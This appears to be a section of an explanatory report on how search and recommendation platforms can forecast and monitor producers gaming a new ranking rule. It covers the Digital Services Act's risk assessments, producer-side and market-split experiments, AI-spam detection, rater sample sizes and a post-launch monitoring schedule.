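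Thresholds cover only the tricks on the developer's list, and a new technology can create others, such as convincing photographs of a test that never took place. They also hold only while the value of a citation stays the same, and that value will rise if more people use the engine. A company can afford to repeat the incentive check whenever a better model appears, but it would probably repeat an expensive pre-launch study less often.

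### What the Digital Services Act requires

EU law requires large platforms to make some predictions of this kind. Under Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), very large online platforms and search engines must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year and before introducing functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. These duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026).

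A major change to a ranking formula could require an assessment, since the article covers risks from a service's design and its algorithms. But the platform first has to decide whether the impact would be critical. If it expects producers to carry on as before, it may conclude that no assessment is necessary and never examine the supply response. A new answer engine with fewer than 45 million users in the EU has no duty to carry out this assessment.

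Low quality isn't one of the risks listed in the DSA. DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* lists the categories as illegal content, fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections and public security, gender-based violence, public health, and physical or mental well-being, and notes that they leave a lot of room for interpretation. Filler that contains dangerous medical advice would fall under public health. A ranking change that made political parties nastier could fall under civic discourse, and one that drove many newspapers out of business might affect the right to information. But a padded pancake recipe or a slideshow of ageing celebrities would be very hard to fit into any category.

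In practice, discussion of systemic risks under the Digital Services Act has focused on other problems. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* finds a strong consensus that disinformation is one of the main risks. The regulators' first report on systemic risks covered mental health, the protection of minors and generative AI, among other subjects, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. Platforms must also consider deliberate manipulation, such as bot networks, according to PPC Land's *systemic risk*. That requirement would cover some coordinated promotion, but not thousands of ordinary site owners who each add a ranked list.

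The same article reports that platforms must keep the supporting documents for three years and give them to regulators on request. If the documents include forecasts of how producers would respond, regulators could compare those forecasts with what happened and begin to learn which forecasting methods work.

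## What monitoring would catch the supply response after launch?

A forecast made before launch is much more useful if someone checks it afterwards. Companies usually check a change with an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version of a product and others the old one. This test can miss the supply response completely, because both groups choose from the same content.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misses it

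Suppose a recipe search engine tests a new rule on half its users that ranks longer pages higher. At first, 72% of searches under the new rule lead to a recipe the user is happy with, compared with 70% under the old one. Over the next year cooks pad their pages, and the padding lowers both figures by 6 percentage points.

| | Old rule | New rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the test begins | 70% | 72% | +2 points |
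| After cooks have padded their pages | 64% | 66% | +2 points |

The test shows a gain of 2 points at the start and the same gain a year later. But if the company had never tried the rule, 70% of searches would still succeed, so readers under the new rule are 4 points worse off. The damage won't always be equal in both groups. If the new rule ranks padded pages higher than the old one does, its lead will shrink or disappear, but the comparison will still leave out the damage that both groups share.

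Most tests also end too soon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. Short tests usually get the direction of an effect right. At Netflix, for example, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the workshop participants named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions.

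Facebook once removed some quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Removing the penalties for clickbait and ad farms had the biggest effect. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos reduced watch time by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but watch time later rose.

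A group that a company keeps on a different version for this long is called a holdout. Facebook's holdout revealed a slow change in users, but like a short test, it couldn't show how publishers would respond if everyone got the same version. Publishers were writing for the users outside the holdout, and almost all of those users still had the clickbait penalty. If Facebook had removed the penalty for all its users, publishers would probably have made more clickbait and the loss would have been larger.

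### Assigning producers instead of users

In a producer-side experiment, the company assigns producers to the old or new rule. The difficulty is that each reader sees only one list, so the two rules have to share it. A method called counterfactual interleaving builds the list like this:

1. Rank every item by the old rule, and then rank every item again by the new rule.
2. Put items from producers in the control group where the old ranking had them.
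3. Put items from producers in the treated group where the new ranking had them.
4. Fill the remaining places with items from producers who are in neither group.
5. If two items need the same place, choose their order at random.

In *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023), Wang and Ba trace the method to Facebook Marketplace, which in 2020 proposed labelling only a small share of producers, such as 1%, to keep clashes rare. That works on a platform with very many producers, but on a smaller platform, 1% of producers would provide very little information. LinkedIn's version, UniCoRn, introduced in *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (2021), allows larger groups and also settles clashes at random.

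Wang and Ba, who work at LinkedIn, show that random tie-breaking can bias the result. Suppose 5% of producers are under the new rule and 95% are under the old one. When the new rule ranks a treated producer's item first, the item the old rule ranks first almost always belongs to a control producer, so the two compete for the same position and the treated item loses half the time. Control items rarely compete with treated ones. The new rule therefore seems to give producers less attention than it would after a full launch. Their solution gives the smaller group better odds when two items compete for a position.

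Even a perfect merger is reliable only if each producer's response doesn't depend on what the others do. In the earlier example of the two cooks, a test on one of them would correctly show that the rule encourages padding. But it would also suggest that cooks benefit, when they are both worse off once both pad. Control producers can also spoil the test by copying successful treated ones.

LinkedIn has another design, which changes the version viewers get but not the version creators get. LinkedIn selects some creators and attaches each viewer to one of them. Viewers attached to half the creators get the new version, and LinkedIn compares how the two groups of creators behave. *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019) says the company matched viewers to creators using the posts each viewer had seen in the previous 90 days. *Improving Ego-Cluster for Network Effect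 Measurement* (2023) warns that the quality of the results depends on how well the clusters are separated. If you read posts by three of the selected creators, LinkedIn can attach you to only one of them, so you may react to the other two's posts while using the wrong version for their group.

### Splitting the market in two

A platform can prevent most of this mixing by dividing producers and users together, so that people see only content from producers in their own group. Leaving the groups mixed carries considerable risk. In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) tested a new rule for promoted videos on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform. They divided the platform into three separate markets, using the new rule in one and the old rule in another. In the third, they randomly assigned each creator to one of the two rules.

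In the mixed market, half the creators were under the new rule, and their videos got 56% of the views, 27% more than the other half got. If the total number of views is fixed, these creators took their extra views from the others, so launching the rule to everyone would give the average creator no extra views. For one outcome, the mixed market showed a significant gain, while the comparison between the separate markets showed a significant loss. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) describes the same problem in markets where buyers have limited budgets.

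Google has observed a supply response by splitting creators and users into separate markets. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), one market reserved places for new and little-seen content, and Google counted the items that succeeded after leaving those places. Within a week, 119% more items had passed 100 positive interactions than in the control market. Over three months, about 50% more had passed much higher thresholds. The gap kept widening because creators in the treated market made more content that caught on. An ordinary A/B test would have missed this effect. However, the measure records popularity, so successful clickbait would raise it too.

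Creators take time to respond. In the test of Kuaishou's *Creator-Side Recommender System*, the number of creators posting each day rose gradually and was 2.9% higher after 21 days. Creators could see likes and comments but not how long people watched, so they might take even longer to discover that a rule rewards watch time.

Splitting viewers and creators into separate markets itself reduces engagement. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Snap in *The Price of Isolation* by using the same rule in every market. When they kept the share of viewers at 10% and reduced the share of creators those viewers could see from 70% to 10%, time spent on new and unfamiliar content fell by 12.3%. In a market with only 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, it fell by 29.8%. Effects on the whole feed were roughly a tenth as large. Google found an even smaller overall effect in *Online Matching*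 (2023), where total engagement fell by 0.05% when 6% of user traffic explored a tenth of the recent videos.

A bigger platform doesn't necessarily avoid this cost. If hundreds of videos would suit you almost equally well, you lose little when the test hides most of them. If a few would suit you far better than all the rest, you will probably lose those. In that case, Shen and colleagues show that the loss in the quality of the best match is about

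1 − p^(1/α),

where p is the share of content that remains and α is smaller when outstanding matches are further above the rest. With α = 10 and p = 0.1, the loss is about 21% however large the platform is. Both groups lose equally, so the comparison between them can still be fair, but it describes how creators behave in a poorer market than the real one.

### Regions, topics and staggered launches

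A company that launches a rule in one region first can compare how content changes there and in a region that doesn't have the rule yet. It has to assume that content in both regions would have changed in the same way without the rule, which it can partly check by comparing their trends before the launch.

Producers who serve both regions distort the comparison between them. Suppose a rule would increase padding by 10 points if it applied everywhere, and a company launches it in one of two equally large regions. Cooks who write only for that region respond fully, while cooks with readers in both respond half as much and show the same padded pages to everyone. If the cooks who serve both supply 60% of the pages in each region, padding rises by 7 points where the rule applies and 3 points where it doesn't. The comparison gives 4 points, less than half of the true effect. Comparing only cooks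 who serve one region would give the correct 10 points, provided the other cooks would respond the same way to a full launch.

A test by language may leak less than one by country, though machine translation makes it easier to publish in both the test language and the comparison language. A test by topic works best where producers specialise. A recipe blogger is unlikely to start writing about car repair because the rule for recipes has changed, but a content farm might switch within a week.

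Some platforms try to prevent leakage by alternating between rules over time. This doesn't work for a slow supply response, because a cook can't pad or shorten a page each time the rule changes. Zhan and colleagues rejected both alternation and clusters for Weixin because its content markets were too interconnected and conditions changed too much over time.

The effects of a test can also outlast it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed some users celebrity videos urging them to go to sleep. Their late-night use rose by 14.75%. The recommender had learned that many of them liked celebrity videos, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. The study concerns users, but a recommender that learns during a producer test could likewise keep favouring the treated producers afterwards. *Seller-Side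 Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) examines how such feedback disturbs tests on sellers. A company should wait before reusing the same groups.

### What to track after everyone has the new rule

Producers keep adapting after experiments end. The most informative measure to track is the gap between an item's score and its quality as rated by people who don't know the score. Suppose the top-scoring tenth of recipes had an average score of 80 and an average rating of 4.1 stars at launch. If a year later the average score is 88 and the average rating is 3.6, writers have learned to raise the score without pleasing readers. Each batch sent to raters should include some recipes saved on launch day. If raters now give those old recipes lower ratings too, their standards have changed and the new recipes may be no worse.

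In *CHASE*, simulated authors produced a gap of this kind over 20 rounds. But *CHASE* describes each document by only 25 features and acknowledges that other properties may have influenced both ranking and quality. A widening gap is therefore a reason to read the pages and find out what changed.

Several cheaper signals can show where to look:

- **The share of views going to new producers.** A sudden rise may mean that content farms have arrived. A fall may mean that the platform has begun to favour established accounts.
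- **Output per producer.** The company should watch the most prolific 1% separately, because a few accounts posting 500 items a day barely move the median.
- **Near-duplicates.** Software can compare short runs of words across pages. This catches templates and copied articles, but not a model that writes each page afresh.
- **Departures of well-rated producers.** If producers whom raters liked stop posting twice as often as the others, average quality will eventually fall even if nobody starts gaming the rule.
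- **The market in optimisation services.** The company can read what consultants advise, follow their prices and buy their services.

Outbrain learned how marketers were deceiving it only when one of them told an account manager. A company can rely less on luck by buying from the market itself. Tang and colleagues point out that most audits of answer engines start from the answers, while theirs started from the producers, from whom they bought two articles. An answer-engine company could make a similar purchase every few months and see which pages appear.

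### Repeating the same searches

Running the same queries every month shows whether bad pages come back after a correction. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) did this for a year with 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Most of the results used affiliate links, which pay a site when its readers buy something, although only a small share of product reviews on the web did. Google's updates noticeably reduced spam, but mostly not for long, as one would expect if producers were adapting. Google told Fortune (2024) that the study had looked narrowly at product reviews and didn't reflect the overall quality of its results. That is a fair limit, and the study also ended before much of the growth in machine-written pages.

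*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) was a later, much larger study, with over a million queries in three rounds. Google completed three core updates and two spam updates during the study, but they seem to have had little effect on the average quality of the sites in its results. The average may hide changes for particular kinds of query. Rating whole sites would also fail to show that a respected newspaper had begun to publish filler.

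The same study shows the danger of relying on a platform's own warnings. Google had displayed a banner above some results warning that they might be low quality. By the third round, the banners had disappeared from the 375 queries that had previously had one, so a count of banners would have shown a great improvement, even though many of those queries still led to low-quality sites.

In 2025, He and Govindan put 10,000 how-to questions to Bing, which provides a useful baseline. Someone could repeat the same questions every year, using a detector that recognises text from newer models, and check a sample of the pages by hand.

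Outsiders may find this monitoring harder in future. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has shown altered results to software it suspects of tracking rankings. One tracking company put the share of affected pages at 8%, and another estimated 5 to 20%, depending on the tracker. In the altered results, links to social networks and forums replaced some of the real ones, so researchers who collect results automatically could mistake the substitution for a change in ranking. Volunteers who record what they see in their own browsers would provide a check.

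### Google's research on AI spam

Google's paper *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes how the company looks for networks of channels that mass-produce AI videos. The system first groups accounts that seem to have the same operator, then examines what and when they post, including repeated scripts, the pace of uploads and how soon a new account uploads its first video. A language model judges the channels and sends uncertain cases to people.

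The model's accuracy varied by subject. For stories read by a synthetic voice, 95% of the violations it flagged were real, and it caught 83% of all violations. For AI-generated sexual material, 95% of its flags were also correct, but it caught only 68% of violations. Its approvals were least reliable in a category for shocking or gory material, where 28% of the videos it approved should have failed.

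A 2026 abstract of the same title, by Liu, Orten and colleagues, reports that the system removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters over six months, or 2.6 per cluster. Reviewers overturned fewer than 1% of decisions, according to Mathur and colleagues. This is encouraging, but the figure could miss errors because some people who lose a channel unfairly may never appeal.

The focus on networks protects individual creators who are experimenting with AI, but the system would probably miss thousands of unconnected creators who each respond to a scoring rule by making filler. A related Google paper, *The Synthetic Gap* (Mathur, Zhao and colleagues), suggests another useful measure, which is how long it takes to deploy a defence after a new kind of abuse appears. It proposes using AI agents to shorten this delay but gives no figures for their accuracy.

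### How many items must people rate?

Suppose 5% of the items people saw at launch were bad, and a company wants to notice if the share reaches 8%. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number of items it needs in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

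This gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,055 items per period. If three people spend five minutes each on every item, reviewing them takes about 264 hours. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would require about 8,150 items per period. The company also needs 1,055 items for each subject it wants to examine separately, and more if many come from the same producer, because items from one producer tend to be good or bad together.

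Raters' mistakes further increase the number of items needed. Suppose raters recognise 80% of bad items and wrongly reject 2% of good ones. A true rise from 5% to 8% then looks like a rise from 5.9% to 8.2%, and the company needs about 1,880 items. The correction for detector error works for raters too, but it can't restore the precision lost to their mistakes. When raters disagree because the definition of "bad" is vague, it is better to rewrite the definition than to hire more raters.

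Repeated checking also produces false alarms. Even if nothing changes, such a test will show a significant rise in 2.5% of months, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be as high as 26%. Confirming each rise with a fresh sample removes most false alarms but delays detection by a month.

### Monitors wear out

Detectors become less reliable as AI models and ways of evading detection change. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, August 2025) found that one of four detectors, Pangram, could keep false alarms on human writing to 0.5% and still find AI text accurately. But *SlopShape* (2026) found that a detector that recognised unedited AI blog posts almost perfectly became unreliable when the posts were reworded. Mathur and colleagues had too little data to test their system on the newest video generators. Google lets its decisions about channels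 expire so that it doesn't enforce them on old evidence.

Checks for gaming have the same weakness. *Scoring Without the Engine* (2026) tested several and found that counting repeated words detected heavy keyword stuffing perfectly. The paper's own content score did no better than chance against tricks its developers hadn't used to calibrate it, such as padding with boilerplate.

Publishing the details of a monitor can also make it unreliable. Google says that once its founders published PageRank, spammers tried to game it by paying each other for links. If producers knew which queries a company checked every month, they could improve their pages for those queries and neglect the rest. The company can publish the overall results but keep the queries secret, replacing some each quarter and keeping the others for comparison. Panels of human raters are harder to game because the easiest way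 to please a careful reader may be to write a better page. But raters who spend only two minutes on a recipe can also be impressed by a nice photograph, so some of them should cook the dish.

### A schedule

The thresholds below are illustrative. A company should set its own before launch, after seeing how much each figure varies in ordinary months.

| What to measure | How often | What triggers action |
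|---|---|---|
| Blind ratings of 1,055 randomly chosen items that people saw | Monthly | The bad share is significantly above its launch level in two samples running |
| Scores and blind ratings of the top-scoring tenth | Monthly | Scores rise and ratings fall for three months |
| Output per producer, near-duplicates and new producers' share of views | Weekly | Any of them rises or falls by half from its launch level |
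| Fixed queries, with blind ratings of the top ten results | Monthly | The average rating falls by 0.3 stars |
| Departures of well-rated producers | Quarterly | They leave 1.5 times as often as other producers |
| Optimisation services on sale | Quarterly | A service profitably raises scores without improving the content |
| Detector accuracy on fresh human and AI text | Monthly, and after each major model release | It misses 20% of AI text or flags 1% of human text |

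Someone also needs the authority to act when a fix might cost engagement or revenue, as Facebook's proposed limits on reshares might have. A company could avoid arguing about this in the middle of a crisis by agreeing on a procedure before launch:

1. When a figure crosses its threshold, an analyst has one week to rule out a fault in the measurement.
2. If the problem is real, a head of content quality, whose pay doesn't depend on revenue or engagement, may reduce the weight of the responsible part of the rule for 60 days. This person needs no one's approval if the expected cost is below 1% of revenue.
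3. A more expensive fix goes to the board, which has 14 days to accept it or give written reasons for refusing. If the board does neither, the fix takes effect.
4. The company keeps rating content after the fix, because producers may take months to change back.

The 1% limit would cover most adjustments to a ranking formula, but Outbrain's 2012 purge, which cost 15 to 20% of revenue, would have gone to the board.
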